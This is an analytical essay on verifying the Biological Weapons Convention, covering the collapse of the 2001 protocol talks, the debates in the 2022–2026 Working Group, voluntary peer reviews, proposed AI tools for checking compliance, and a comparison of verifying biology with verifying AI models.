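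The safeguards that protected the companies also limited what visitors could learn. A team could compare the rooms, equipment and staff it was shown with the declaration, and ask about any differences. It could not establish what happened in a closed room, what the staff had done the month before or whether the same government had another laboratory elsewhere. It also could not easily judge the purpose of the work. In the House Committee on Government Reform hearing transcript *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002), the State Department official Edward Lacey testified that judging purpose usually required information from people with direct knowledge of a programme. Defectors had supplied that information in the Soviet and Iraqi cases.

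The trials were a better measure of the burden of visits than of their ability to detect violations. The hosts were presumably running lawful sites and wanted the exercise to succeed. A harder test would have been to give a host 14 days' notice of a visit, let it hide a mock production line, and see whether four visitors could find the line.

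## Why the protocol collapsed in 2001

The Ad Hoc Group began its 24th session in Geneva on 23 July 2001, hoping to finish the protocol before the Review Conference that November. Over the first two days, delegates speaking for more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks endorsed the composite text as the basis for a final deal. Two more states followed on the morning of 25 July, according to Pearson and colleagues.

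The chief American negotiator, Mahley, then told the group that the United States was "unable to support the current text, even with changes" (Mahley, 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). At a press conference later that day, he said that he saw no point in returning to the older rolling text, which had the same structure, and that no protocol was better than this one (Mahley, 2001, *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*).

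Few delegates were surprised when the United States rejected the protocol. *Allergic Reaction*, an article by Rosenberg urging Washington to accept the text, reports that American negotiators sat in silence through the spring session while others discussed it. The new Bush administration was reviewing its policy, and press reports had predicted a rejection since April. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, by Whitehair and Brugger, reports that a State Department official said on 25 July that the review had found 37 problems with the text.

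The group worked by consensus, so one refusal was enough to stop it from adopting the protocol. The other governments could have agreed a treaty among themselves, as supporters of a ban on landmines had done in 1997, but they did not want one without the United States. Rissanen (2001), in *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision*, reports that the European Union disagreed with the American reasoning but accepted that the group could not carry on as usual. Iran argued that a protocol would be effective only if every country with advanced biotechnology joined.

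Delegates spent the remaining weeks drafting a report on their work, but could not finish it because they disagreed over whether to blame the United States. The session ended on 17 August with no further talks planned.

In the final hours of the Review Conference, on 7 December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*). Members suspended the conference, which *Left in Limbo* (Rissanen, 2002) calls unprecedented. The mandate was still legally in force when Ward wrote in 2004, but the group had not met since August 2001. BWC members still decide by consensus, so one government could block an agreement today.

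### The American case against the text

Mahley began by saying that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of sites where someone could do weapons work, and that the sites changed too often for any full list to stay accurate. Two weeks earlier, Edward Lacey of the State Department had told a subcommittee of the House Committee on Government Reform that such a list would have to include brewers, yogurt makers and many university laboratories.

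The composite text therefore required states to declare only some relevant sites, and Mahley considered the selection almost random. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of the declared sites. Most visits would go to countries with large biotechnology industries, which he thought were the least likely to be making weapons. Mahley called this "twice-removed randomness" and argued that it would not deter anyone.

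Mahley also told the group that American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and had concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. This claim was the basis for rejecting the text "even with changes" instead of seeking a stronger one. Outsiders could not check the claim because the policy review was secret.

Mahley's second concern was biodefence. The United States had described a larger programme than any other country in the talks, so it had more secrets to protect. Limited declarations would let a cheating state hide work at sites it did not have to declare, while complete ones would expose too much. As an example, he told the House subcommittee that the United States would declare where its biodefence sites were and, separately, which sites worked with listed agents. An enemy could combine the two entries to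 learn which agents American scientists were preparing for, and then choose a different one.

Pearson and colleagues replied that the declarations would not have required a state to reveal its vulnerabilities, and that other governments with biodefence programmes accepted the text. They also pointed out that the United States already published more about its biodefence than any other country. An enemy could presumably have learned a lot from those publications even without a protocol.

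The third concern was trade secrets. Mahley argued that a plant's capacity shows how large a market its owner expects, and that a production line's layout can show how the company saves money. A visitor might work out either from an ordinary tour. To prevent this, companies would have to close doors and cover equipment constantly, and a rival or a hostile government could then treat the closed doors as suspicious. Tóth had already partly addressed this by barring visitors from mentioning a refusal of access in their final report.

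Mahley also told the group that parts of the text conflicted with requirements for US Senate ratification, but he did not list them. The administration had good reason to worry, since the previous one had accepted 28 conditions to win Senate approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### The comparison with chemical weapons plants

Negotiators had borrowed many of their ideas from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Mahley thought this was a basic mistake. The ingredients of chemical weapons also have lawful uses, but for economic reasons companies make them at a limited number of plants. Because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive, those plants need equipment that an inspector can recognise. If a state fails to declare such a plant, that is suspicious in itself.

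Lacey testified that a militarily useful chemical arsenal takes many tons of agent, while a comparable biological one takes pounds. A government could make that amount in a small part of an ordinary building.

Pearson and colleagues compared the visits under the composite text with the inspections the chemical inspectorate had planned for 2000. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents and their closest ingredients, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk.

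| Type of site | Sites | Inspections or visits a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals | 35 | 25 | 71% |
| Schedule 2 chemicals | 178 | 67 | 38% |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 429 | 34 | 8% |
| Other organic chemical plants | 5,500 | 6 | 0.1% |
| Declared biological sites under the composite text | 2,500 (assumed) | 90 at most | 3.6% |

These figures partly support each side. Chemical inspectors concentrate on a few hundred dangerous sites, and Mahley was right that biology has no equally short list. But the protocol's visits would have reached a much larger share of declared biological sites than chemical inspections did of ordinary chemical plants. The 0.1% rate for those plants is unusually low because their inspections began only in May 2000, but even ten times as many inspections would have reached only about 1% of the plants.

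The chemical treaty also leaves out more than Mahley implied. Plants do not have to declare Schedule 1 production of less than 100 grams a year, or an unused ability to make listed chemicals. Pearson and colleagues thought Mahley's picture of a recognisable weapons plant was out of date, since Iraq had made agent as needed instead of storing it. They added that routine inspections directly affected fewer than 40% of the chemical treaty's members. Visits under the protocol would also have been uneven, but the United States had accepted uneven inspections in the chemical treaty.

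James Leonard, a former ambassador who had helped negotiate the BWC, told the House subcommittee that the chemical and nuclear treaties, like the BWC, depend on a government's intent and deal with dual-use technology. He thought both were reasonably well verified, but he agreed that a ban on biological weapons was much harder to verify. The difference is one of degree, but it is large, mainly because a useful quantity of a biological weapon is so small.

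### How likely random visits were to find a cheat

Mahley put no figure on his "twice-removed randomness", but a simple formula can test it. Suppose that R sites worldwide could be used for weapons work, that states declare D of them, and that inspectors visit V of the declared sites at random each year. If an illicit site is equally likely to be any of the R, the chance that its government has declared it is D/R. The chance that inspectors visit a given declared site is V/D. Multiplying the two gives the chance of a visit to the illicit site:

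(D/R) × (V/D) = V/R

A longer list of declared sites would include more of the illicit ones, but inspectors would visit each site less often. Under these assumptions, the two effects cancel out, so only more visits would help.

With 10,000 relevant sites and 100 visits a year, slightly above the composite text's limit of 90, a given site would have a 1% chance of being visited each year. If inspectors drew a fresh sample each year, that chance would rise to about 10% over ten years. If a two-day visit exposed an illicit site one time in five, the site's chance of exposure would be 0.2% a year, or about 2% over ten years.

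A figure of 10,000 sites is probably too favourable to the protocol, because Mahley's estimate of thousands or tens of thousands covered only the United States. No country would have received more than seven random visits a year. In a country with 10,000 relevant sites, a randomly placed illicit site would have had at most a 0.07% chance of a visit each year.

But governments choose weapons sites deliberately. A government that had read the protocol and meant to cheat would use an undeclared site, where the chance of a random visit is zero. The formula therefore overstates what random visits could find when a government plans carefully.

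The estimate understates what inspectors could find if the government did not avoid declared sites, because negotiators had tried to pick the sites most useful for weapons work. If 80% of illicit programmes were at declared sites, and inspectors visited 3.6% of those sites a year, the chance of their visiting the site of a given programme that year would be 2.9%. This advantage would shrink as governments learned the criteria and moved their programmes elsewhere.

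The visits might have been most useful for forcing secret weapons programmes out of commercial plants. Rosenberg cites Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, who thought a government would ideally hide a programme in such a plant, where it could buy dual-use equipment without attracting attention. If inspectors might visit the plant, the government would have to work in secret somewhere else, with the risks that involves. That would have been a serious obstacle for a programme as large as the Soviet one, but would have mattered much less to a government that needed only one room, which Ward thought was enough space to make a devastating quantity of biological agent.

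### The case for judging the protocol as a whole

Pearson and colleagues objected that Mahley had judged the visits in isolation. They expected declarations, visits, requests for clarification and investigations to work together. A government's declaration might conflict with trade records, published research or another state's intelligence. Other members could then ask about the difference and, if the answers raised more doubts, request an investigation. Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2001) likewise attributed the protocol's deterrent value to the way its parts reinforced one another.

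Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year there is a 10% chance that a defector or satellite reveals a hidden site, a 50% chance that other states then win the vote for an investigation, and a 40% chance that investigators find evidence. The chance of exposing the site is then 2% a year, even if no random visit could reach it. Under the BWC alone, the chance of getting an investigation approved is close to zero because of the veto in the Security Council.

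The two sides disagreed less about this part of the text. Mahley told reporters that investigations of particularly suspicious places might have some value, though not within this protocol. Leonard answered the objection that a cheat would clean up before inspectors arrived by saying that cleaning up had sometimes failed in Iraq, and that a government could never be sure nobody would defect. A right to ask questions at least lets inspectors collect explanations like the one Leonard recalled from Iraq, which said it had imported so much growth medium because someone had accidentally added a zero to the order.

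Pearson and colleagues wrote that the protocol had been presented only as an additional tool, not as a "universal panacea". They thought it should be compared with the BWC as it stood. By that standard, it would clearly have been an improvement. Mahley answered that information can be new without being useful, and that the United States would lose secrets under the protocol.

Supporters also argued, less convincingly, that a government planning to cheat would probably stay out of the protocol for fear of exposure. John Bolton told the Review Conference in November that he expected cheats to join, and that membership would give them a "safe harbor" and everyone else a false sense of security. His worry was reasonable, because the Soviet Union had cheated while a member of the BWC. A protocol mild enough to reassure drug companies might not have deterred many cheats.

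American negotiators were partly responsible for how mild the protocol was. Rosenberg writes that they insisted on exemptions for biodefence sites, opposed declarations by production plants other than vaccine factories, and obtained both the ban on sampling during visits and the milder wording on the purpose of random visits. Rosenberg was campaigning for the protocol, but Sood (2001), in *Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood*, made a similar complaint for India on the day of the rejection. He objected to exemptions for biodefence, high-containment laboratories and production plants, and to the weakening of random visits.

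The United States had also supported the general approach for years. In July 1998 it joined 28 other states in a paper calling for declarations, visits, investigations and a permanent organisation. It submitted only about 16 of the more than 450 working papers in the talks, and Pearson and colleagues found none that set out the basic objections Mahley raised in 2001. Mahley maintained that his delegation had voiced them since 1995. The record supports him on one point, which is that American officials had consistently denied that any protocol could verify the BWC. However, they had negotiated for six years on the understanding that it would provide something less than verification.

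### The dispute over exports and cooperation

Many developing countries instead wanted the protocol because they objected to Western export controls. Article X promised peaceful exchange, but Western governments were refusing to sell some biological equipment to countries they suspected of wanting weapons. They coordinated these refusals through the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting states. Article III's ban on assistance gave them a legal reason to refuse. The countries they turned down called the system arbitrary and discriminatory.

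Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, gives the most detailed account of what these countries proposed. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led the effort. Under their plan, a state would have to license an export if the buyer promised to use it only for permitted purposes. If the state still refused after consultations, the buyer could appeal to a panel of independent experts, whose majority decision would be binding. States would also have to abolish export-control groups such as the Australia Group.

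Western delegations objected that a promise from a suspected cheat was worth very little. To win before the panel, an exporter would have to show that the buyer was doing prohibited work, which might mean revealing secret sources. The objection was serious, because countries that had been unable for more than a decade to prove the Soviet programme existed would have struggled to satisfy such a panel.

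The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also wanted help with public health and biotechnology. Some members proposed that richer states be legally required to help pay for laboratories and vaccine plants. In 1999 the movement suggested making fewer random visits whenever requests for technical assistance exceeded the planned number. In a year with many requests, there might have been no random visits. The movement also wanted a committee to oversee cooperation and decide by majority vote, but the United States wanted the committee to act only by consensus.

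A country with few laboratories and no expectation of a biological attack had little to gain from inspections, so unsurprisingly it asked for something else in return. Sood told the group that developing countries needed to be certain of getting technology vital for food and health. Mahley replied that the BWC was "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty". Ward treats such demands as a distraction from arms control, or worse.

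Tóth gave each side part of what it wanted. The composite text included the cooperation committee and detailed goals for fighting disease, but guaranteed at least 60 random visits a year. For exports, it offered guidelines that each state could apply as it saw fit, with no binding panel. Mahley told the House subcommittee that most of the article on exports largely reflected Western values. He objected mainly to its final section, under which the protocol's first review conference would consider banning biological exports to states that had not joined. Members could have adopted the ban by a two-thirds vote. Leonard thought negotiators could easily fix that problem.

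### Whether the talks would have failed anyway

Ward argues that Russia and the leading non-aligned states would have blocked the composite text if the United States had not, because it contained so little of what they wanted. His argument deserves attention because he was at the negotiations, but he was also defending his own side's record.

Russia had asked for definitions of more than a dozen terms, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes". It also wanted laboratories to count as compliant if they held less than a threshold quantity of an agent. Because microbes multiply quickly, a weapons programme could have legally kept a small stock and grown more when needed. According to Ward, a Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the BWC because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also proposed excluding evidence from defectors, who had done more than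 anyone to expose the Soviet programme. Tóth repeated the wording of Article I in his definitions, which left Russia deeply dissatisfied.

The spring session had gone badly. On 4 May, China, Iran, Pakistan and other states said that wide differences remained and called for a return to the rolling text. A few days later, nine countries, including India and Mexico, repeated the demand for binding rules on exports. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks from the protocol, and Pakistan wanted a right to refuse investigations on national security grounds. In the week of the rejection, Mahley quoted a delegation that still wanted states to dissolve their separate export-control groups once the protocol took effect.

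By late July, several of these governments sounded more willing to settle. Sood told the group that the composite text was close to a final solution and needed only "limited adjustments", though he still wanted changes on exports. Iran offered to negotiate seriously on the basis of the text. Rissanen reports a suspicion that a few states endorsed the text only to "score cheap points", since they expected the United States to reject it. That may explain Iran's sudden flexibility, but it fits India less well, because Sood went through the text's provisions and named specific faults.

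Ward acknowledged that China and some non-aligned states had also challenged the chairmen's compromise drafts of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test-ban treaty. Those drafts still became treaties after the West made further concessions. Ward thought the opposition in 2001 was broader and more intense. Leonard believed that determined American leadership could have overcome it, the kind George H. W. Bush showed when, as vice-president, he went to Geneva in person to press for a chemical weapons treaty.

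The support of more than 50 states therefore doesn't prove that they were close to agreeing on a protocol. They had accepted the text as a basis for negotiation, and any one of them could still have blocked the result. Australia, which wanted the protocol, told the group that its success depended on much more than the American decision. The talks could well have failed over exports or investigations. But Ward goes too far in calling that failure inevitable, because the American rejection ended the talks before any state had to make a final choice.

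### Industry, biodefence and the change of government

Some critics suspected that drug companies had persuaded the administration to reject the text. Mahley denied this, although he acknowledged that the cost to industry was part of the decision. American officials had consulted drug companies since the start of the talks and used some of their suggestions. The ban on sampling during visits gave the companies the protection they wanted for their strains of microbes.

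Companies therefore influenced the text, but little evidence suggests that they caused its collapse. Rosenberg reports that their trade associations were avoiding a position on it in 2001. She accuses officials of encouraging industry's complaints and using them to hide their own concerns. European drug companies, some of them part of the same multinational groups, had cooperated with governments that supported the protocol. Mahley himself told the House subcommittee that exempting drug companies would probably have made little difference, though he opposed an exemption. If trade secrets had been the main problem, the United States could have asked for that exemption instead of rejecting the whole approach.

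Senior officials also overstated the risk. Pearson and colleagues quote Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, warning that Libyan and Iraqi inspectors could start "poking around American pharmaceutical companies". Under the protocol, inspectors would have worked for an international organisation, not for a rival government. Mahley had corrected the same mistake at the House hearing two weeks earlier.

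Biodefence probably mattered more. American negotiators had spent years narrowing what states would declare about it, and the country had secret projects to protect, which the *New York Times* revealed that September. The United States had also run trial inspections at some of its own government sites. Alan Zelicoff, a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, told the House subcommittee that White House staff under President Bill Clinton had tried to suppress the results. Mahley did not endorse that charge, but he confirmed that the trials had raised questions about how much visitors could conclude from what they saw. Without the results, it is hard to tell whether officials worried more about what the visits exposed than about how little they found.

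The clearest difference between 1994 and 2001 was the change of administration. American officials had believed since 1991 that nobody could effectively verify the BWC. The Clinton administration shared this view but negotiated anyway, because it thought greater openness could still deter cheating. The George W. Bush administration made much the same technical assessment but decided that the openness was not worth the risk. Doubts about verification alone therefore cannot explain the rejection. On 10 July, Mahley and Lacey had both told the House subcommittee that a protocol could in principle strike an acceptable balance between risks and benefits, although Mahley thought other countries were unlikely to agree to one.

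Secretary of State Colin Powell claimed that Clinton's administration would probably have rejected the protocol too. Whitehair and Brugger report that Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy on Clinton's National Security Council, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol. Each was defending an administration they had served. Harris may have been too confident, since Ward describes Clinton's officials as sharply divided and Mahley complained that nobody senior had taken charge.

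Rosenberg thought the new administration's real motive was a general dislike of arms control treaties. Mahley denied that the decision was part of any larger pattern. On 1 November, after someone had posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, Bush proposed alternatives, including national criminal laws, a code of conduct for scientists, and a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks and alleged attacks. These proposals are some evidence of what his administration disliked, because they would have let outsiders investigate after something had gone wrong but did not include routine visits to laboratories and factories.

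## The working group since 2022

After the protocol talks collapsed in 2001, BWC members did not take up verification again until the Ninth Review Conference at the end of 2022. The conference created a Working Group, open to every member, to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. The group's tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December, so its outcome is not yet known.

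### A mandate that both sides could accept

The conference asked the group to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures" on seven topics, according to the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The topics are cooperation in peaceful biology, scientific developments, confidence-building and transparency, compliance and verification, national implementation, the treaty's organisation and finances, and help under Article VII, which commits members to assist a state that a violation has endangered. The conference also told the group to work out how to set up two lasting bodies, one to advise on science and one to promote cooperation.

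Diplomats chose the word "possible" to avoid settling in advance whether new measures would be binding, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The conference also recorded that it was not changing or replacing the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate, so governments that wanted to resume those talks gave nothing up. Developing countries got a promise of work on cooperation. The group could only make recommendations, by consensus, for a later conference to consider. No government had to concede much in 2022, which probably explains the agreement better than any change in governments' positions. This also left the hard questions unresolved when the drafting began.

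The United States had changed its position. In *U.S. Approach to the Working Group* (2023), President Joe Biden's administration said it had strongly supported creating the group, and it accepted that the work might lead to negotiations on a supplementary agreement. But its technical argument was close to Mahley's in 2001, and it also concluded that routine inspections could not verify compliance.

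The United States still rejected random visits, but it was willing to consider much of the rest of what the 2001 protocol had contained. It suggested turning some or all of the CBMs into binding annual declarations. It also suggested a "toolbox" for specific suspicions, with rapid investigations of alleged attacks and possibly a procedure for questions about particular sites. It wanted the working group to explore a permanent organisation as well.

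The conference gave the group 15 days of meetings a year for four years and urged it to finish by the end of 2025, but it did not. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the December 2025 session closed without a final report and that the chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, called an extra session for February. Members took the days for it from the session planned for August 2026, shortening that session to a week.

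### What the draft report would create

| Topic | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Cooperation | A cooperation mechanism with its own fund |
| Science | An advisory mechanism that reports every year |
| Confidence-building | A review of the CBMs in each five-year cycle |
| Verification | A further working group, open to all members |
| National implementation | Education about the treaty, among other steps |
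| Help under Article VII | A database, reached through a shared web portal |
| Organisation and finance | More staff for the ISU, in numbers still undecided |

The science mechanism is the most developed of these. Governments would send experts to a large Review Group, which would meet in Geneva once a year. A smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would prepare reports. Temporary groups could study particular subjects, normally at 60 days' notice. Members would pay for the committee through their compulsory contributions to the treaty's budget.

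Delegations argued in August 2026 over how often the experts should report. Britain objected that holding five annual reports until a Review Conference would seriously undermine the advice, according to the United Nations transcript *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. France, Germany and the United States also wanted frequent reports. Russia replied that Article XII assigns the review of new science to the Review Conferences. The next day the delegations settled on annual reports to all members and a five-year compilation for the Review Conference.

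The working group did not settle whether experts must declare conflicts of interest. Canada pointed out that scientists do this routinely. Meyer asked what would happen to an expert who lied, and whether the expert or the government that appointed them would be blamed. Russia feared that states would use groundless accusations to block experts. India proposed making the declarations voluntary. The question matters because governments will nominate the experts, and some governments accuse one another of breaking the treaty.

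A standing body could at least hold regular briefings on subjects that members now learn about at lunchtime events. UNODA's programme for August lists a briefing on biological risks by staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must cover AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture and materiel.

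The cooperation mechanism would have a broad Advisory Group, a small Steering Group to oversee it, and a fund. India reminded delegates in August that contributions to the fund were originally going to be compulsory, and that members had made them voluntary in search of consensus. Developing countries would therefore get a permanent place to ask for help, but no guaranteed money.

The October 2025 draft would start a review of the CBMs at the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027, to consider revising the forms and adding new ones. It would have the ISU run more training and set up a network of volunteer experts to help states file. States that struggle could send partial returns, but only as an interim step towards complete ones. The ISU would also compile factual information on returns so that members could look for trends. This falls well short of assessing what states report, but it would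 give officials a source besides the returns.

Members agree that the Tenth Review Conference should set up another working group on verification. Even complete success this December would therefore produce only a place to discuss inspections, binding declarations and a procedure for investigating a suspect laboratory, without establishing any of them.

### The August 2026 session

Meyer tracks progress by colour, with green for text that delegations have accepted in a formal meeting and yellow for text accepted only in informal talks. About 60% of the draft was green or yellow when the February session began and 75% when it ended. When the August session closed on the 21st, the ISU put the figure at 93.5%.

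The percentage exaggerates how close governments are, because disagreement over a two-word phrase such as "by consensus" can hold up a whole paragraph. Green text is also provisional, since no government has to stand by the parts it accepted if members do not adopt the whole report. Meyer told delegates he had no doubt that some would reopen green text in December.

At the start of the week, Meyer asked delegations to confirm the yellow text. They balked at the first paragraph and then at several others, although they had already accepted the wording informally. CBW Events describes Meyer asking what the point was of sending people to informal talks. Russia refused to confirm several paragraphs on the science mechanism until another delegation accepted one in a different part of the report. Such bargaining is ordinary, but it means a dispute over one topic can stall work on others.

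Meyer then split the disputes among small groups, which made faster progress. This was difficult for small delegations, some of which had only one person available and could not attend several meetings at once.

Peru led the group on CBMs. Russia wanted the report to ensure that members would consider existing proposals, such as its own for a form on military laboratories abroad, while other states wanted recognition for voluntary transparency exercises. Peru's compromise covered both. The United States and Iran each asked for more time but accepted the text that afternoon, which settled the whole CBM section.

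The Netherlands found a compromise on what the next verification group should discuss. The compromise text follows the structure of Article I, covering prohibited activities, then agents and toxins and their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. According to the United Nations transcript, the Dutch facilitator told delegates that the text avoided prescribing too much of what experts should discuss. The wording therefore leaves open how to judge whether a quantity is justified.

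### What governments still disagree about

Some governments want the new bodies to act only by consensus, and others object that this would give every state a veto. According to the United Nations transcript of the final meeting, when Germany asked to put "by consensus" in brackets in one paragraph on the science mechanism, Russia withdrew its support for including the compromise wording and asked to return to the chair's earlier text. A consensus rule would particularly harm scientific advice, because one government could suppress an unwelcome finding. Some delegations that favour consensus would accept reports that set out the experts' differing views, which would remove much of the problem.

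A related question is whether only the Review Conference should be able to take decisions, or the annual Meeting of States Parties as well. If only the Review Conference could, and it failed to appoint the science committee, for example, the appointment might have to wait five years for the next conference.

Governments also disagree about whether all verification measures must be legally binding. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) wants a binding protocol that covers every article of the treaty and includes "an effective verification mechanism". It says most members agree, and cites the VEREX experts to counter those who call the BWC unverifiable. Iran also wants binding verification. Other delegations think a system needs a binding core but could also include voluntary measures.

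In August, the United States questioned the references to binding measures. In February it had proposed confining the next group's work on verification to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted to include cooperation under Article X, and others pointed out that further articles, such as Article III, also contain prohibitions. India asked that any arrangements apply equally to all members.

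Russia's position is less credible because Russia opposed so much of the protocol in the 1990s. A protocol covering every article would also revive the argument about exports that nearly ended the earlier talks. Still, Russia is right that voluntary measures have not verified anything so far.

Delegations now argue about exports under the term "unilateral coercive measures", the diplomatic name for economic and trade sanctions. India and Norway led the talks on it, drawing on language from earlier Review Conferences and the Chemical Weapons Convention. They urged delegations to separate what they needed from what they merely preferred. Members accepted a paragraph urging states not to hamper one another's economic or technological development.

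The working group's members could not agree on the next proposal, that states keep their rules on transfers consistent with the convention. China, Cuba and Iran wanted it to mention Article X by name, and Iran also wanted it to cover export controls. The United States, France, Germany and Japan wanted it to refer only to the convention as a whole. At an earlier meeting, the United States also asked for a sentence saying that national controls on transfers help prevent proliferation (United Nations, 2026). A mention of Article X would create no new duty, but an importing country could quote it when a supplier refused a sale.

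The United States objected to letting the cooperation fund take money from donors that are not BWC members. Every other delegation that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors. The main donor at stake is the European Union, which is not a member of the treaty. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not. In February, members had also discussed whether large donors should be able to observe the Steering Group, which some thought would give those donors too much influence.

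CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, and notes that their ministers agreed a week before the August session to cooperate more closely on the BWC. But some of the objections in August came from the United States. It stood alone on outside donors and in opposing any reference to geographical or gender balance among the scientific experts. It also wanted to delete a mention of the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that China supports.

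European governments mostly pushed for stronger institutions. France and Germany wanted frequent scientific reports, outside funding, and a rule on conflicts of interest. Spain insisted on gender balance. India acted mainly as a broker.

Only five working days remained after August. On his last day in Geneva, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, said that he was optimistic but that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". On 7 December UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates by video to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

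The annual members' meeting follows on 14–16 December and will set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference. Meyer has suggested finding a way for that conference to put some decisions into effect at once. If it only starts another process, members may have to wait for the following conference, in 2032. If the working group fails, CBW Events doubts that governments would pay for four more years of talks. Some individual delegates are already wondering about working through a different forum. One candidate is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which could cover investigations of alleged attacks and has no equivalent of the convention's Article X to argue about.

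### Voluntary visits and peer reviews

Some governments have held peer reviews without waiting for an agreement. In a peer review, a state invites foreign experts to examine how it carries out the treaty, and sometimes to tour a laboratory. The UN does not seem to publish a count, but at least five exercises took place between 2013 and 2018. France ran a pilot in Paris in 2013, and Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands held a joint review in 2015. Germany opened its army's Institute of Microbiology in Munich to visitors in 2016, so outsiders have seen some of the rooms that its returns describe. Morocco hosted a review in 2017, and Georgia hosted the last of the five in 2018, at the laboratory that Russia had accused of weapons work.

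The visitors to Georgia reported seeing nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes. Their report is weak evidence about the laboratory, since the host had chosen the site, the date and the guests. The visit is better evidence that a government can show foreigners round a sensitive laboratory without serious harm, which was also the main finding of the trial visits in the 1990s. The experts presumably learn from such visits too, because officials seldom see how other countries license laboratories or enforce their laws. The Biden administration valued them for this reason, and thought they could increase confidence that states were carrying out Articles III and IV.

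Governments that want a binding protocol worry that voluntary visits distract from it. A state can host a friendly tour, get credit for openness and still oppose inspections it could not control. Russia declined to join the Georgian visit and was not persuaded by it. In February 2026, some delegations strongly opposed listing particular transparency proposals in the report.

The visits cannot have caused the deadlock over a binding system, because negotiations had stopped 12 years before France held its pilot. They may make the deadlock easier to accept, though there is little evidence either way. To address the complaint, the October 2025 draft states that voluntary activities are no substitute for verification but could inform talks on it. The draft would also create an online platform, funded by voluntary contributions, to store what governments learn from these activities.

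Those lessons would be more useful if some exercises tested whether visitors can detect deception. A host could hide a mock production line, or leave a laboratory out of its return, and see whether the visitors noticed. Without such tests, further successful tours would add little to what the first five showed.

### Using AI to check compliance

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". American diplomats sought partners at the Assembly that autumn. The next public step was a lunchtime panel on AI tools, which the United States and Germany held in Geneva on 19 August 2026, during the Working Group's session. The American delegation does not seem to have asked the group to include an AI verification system in its report.

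The panel's description was more cautious than the president's speech. It separated practical uses possible soon from longer-term ones that must wait until AI models are "more mature" and more of the necessary data is available. Another event that week, run by the UN's disarmament research institute and the ISU, presented scientific tools as aids to confidence-building and transparency. Neither description promised a system that could be used to declare a state compliant.

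The most obvious early use of AI is to read the returns, since few officials do. An AI system could translate them, compare each laboratory's entries from year to year and list the contradictions. It could then search scientific papers, job advertisements, company registers and satellite images for laboratories a state had not reported. Trade data might be even more valuable, as it was in Iraq. These uses fit Zakaria and Naik's idea of looking for signs of risky activity.

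Access to data is a bigger obstacle than the quality of the models. Most returns are still restricted, and even the ISU's translation tool cannot process those. Customs and company purchasing records are often confidential. A secret programme would also try to leave no trace in these sources, as the Soviet one did for years.

Even a good tool would raise many false alarms. Suppose 20,000 sites worldwide could be used for weapons work and 20 of them are. A system that flagged 80% of the illicit sites and 2% of the legitimate ones would produce 16 correct alarms and about 400 false ones. Fewer than one flagged site in 25 would be illicit, so a flag would be far too weak a basis for accusing a government.

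The same invented figures also show why the tool might be worth having. Inspectors making 90 visits a year, the most random visits the 2001 protocol would have allowed, could expect to reach an illicit site about once in 11 years if they chose sites at random. Choosing among the flagged sites, they would reach three or four in the first year. Random visits were the weakest part of the protocol, and better targeting would answer much of the American case against them, but inspectors would still need permission to enter.

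Nobody knows what the real error rates would be. Developers usually test a detection system on cases where they know the answer, but there are only a handful of confirmed biological weapons programmes, most of them decades old. Developers could test the system on invented programmes, but those would reflect what the designers expect a violator to do.

Trust would be a separate problem. A government accused on the basis of an American system's output would ask to see the data and the method, and the United States might refuse in order to protect its intelligence sources. Russia and the United States would hardly accept results from each other's systems. An international body could run the software on data that all members can inspect, but the ISU has no mandate to assess returns, by hand or by machine, and members could change that only by consensus.

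## How far AI resembles biology as a thing to verify

A ban on AI weapons assistance would be easier to verify than the BWC at the companies that train the most capable models, and at least as hard elsewhere. Those companies are few, and they depend on very large data centers and scarce chips. But a trained model is a file, and people can copy it, alter it and run it on far less equipment than its developer needed to train it.

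| | Biology | The most capable AI models | Smaller, copied or modified models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the ban covers | Agents and toxins with no peaceful justification | Help that materially eases making or using weapons | The same |
| Sites that matter | Thousands or tens of thousands in the United States alone | About a dozen developers and hundreds of large data centres | Any building with a few suitable computers |
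| What an inspector could observe | Rooms, equipment, staff and microbes | Chips, power use, records and the model's answers to test questions | The same, but only after finding the model |
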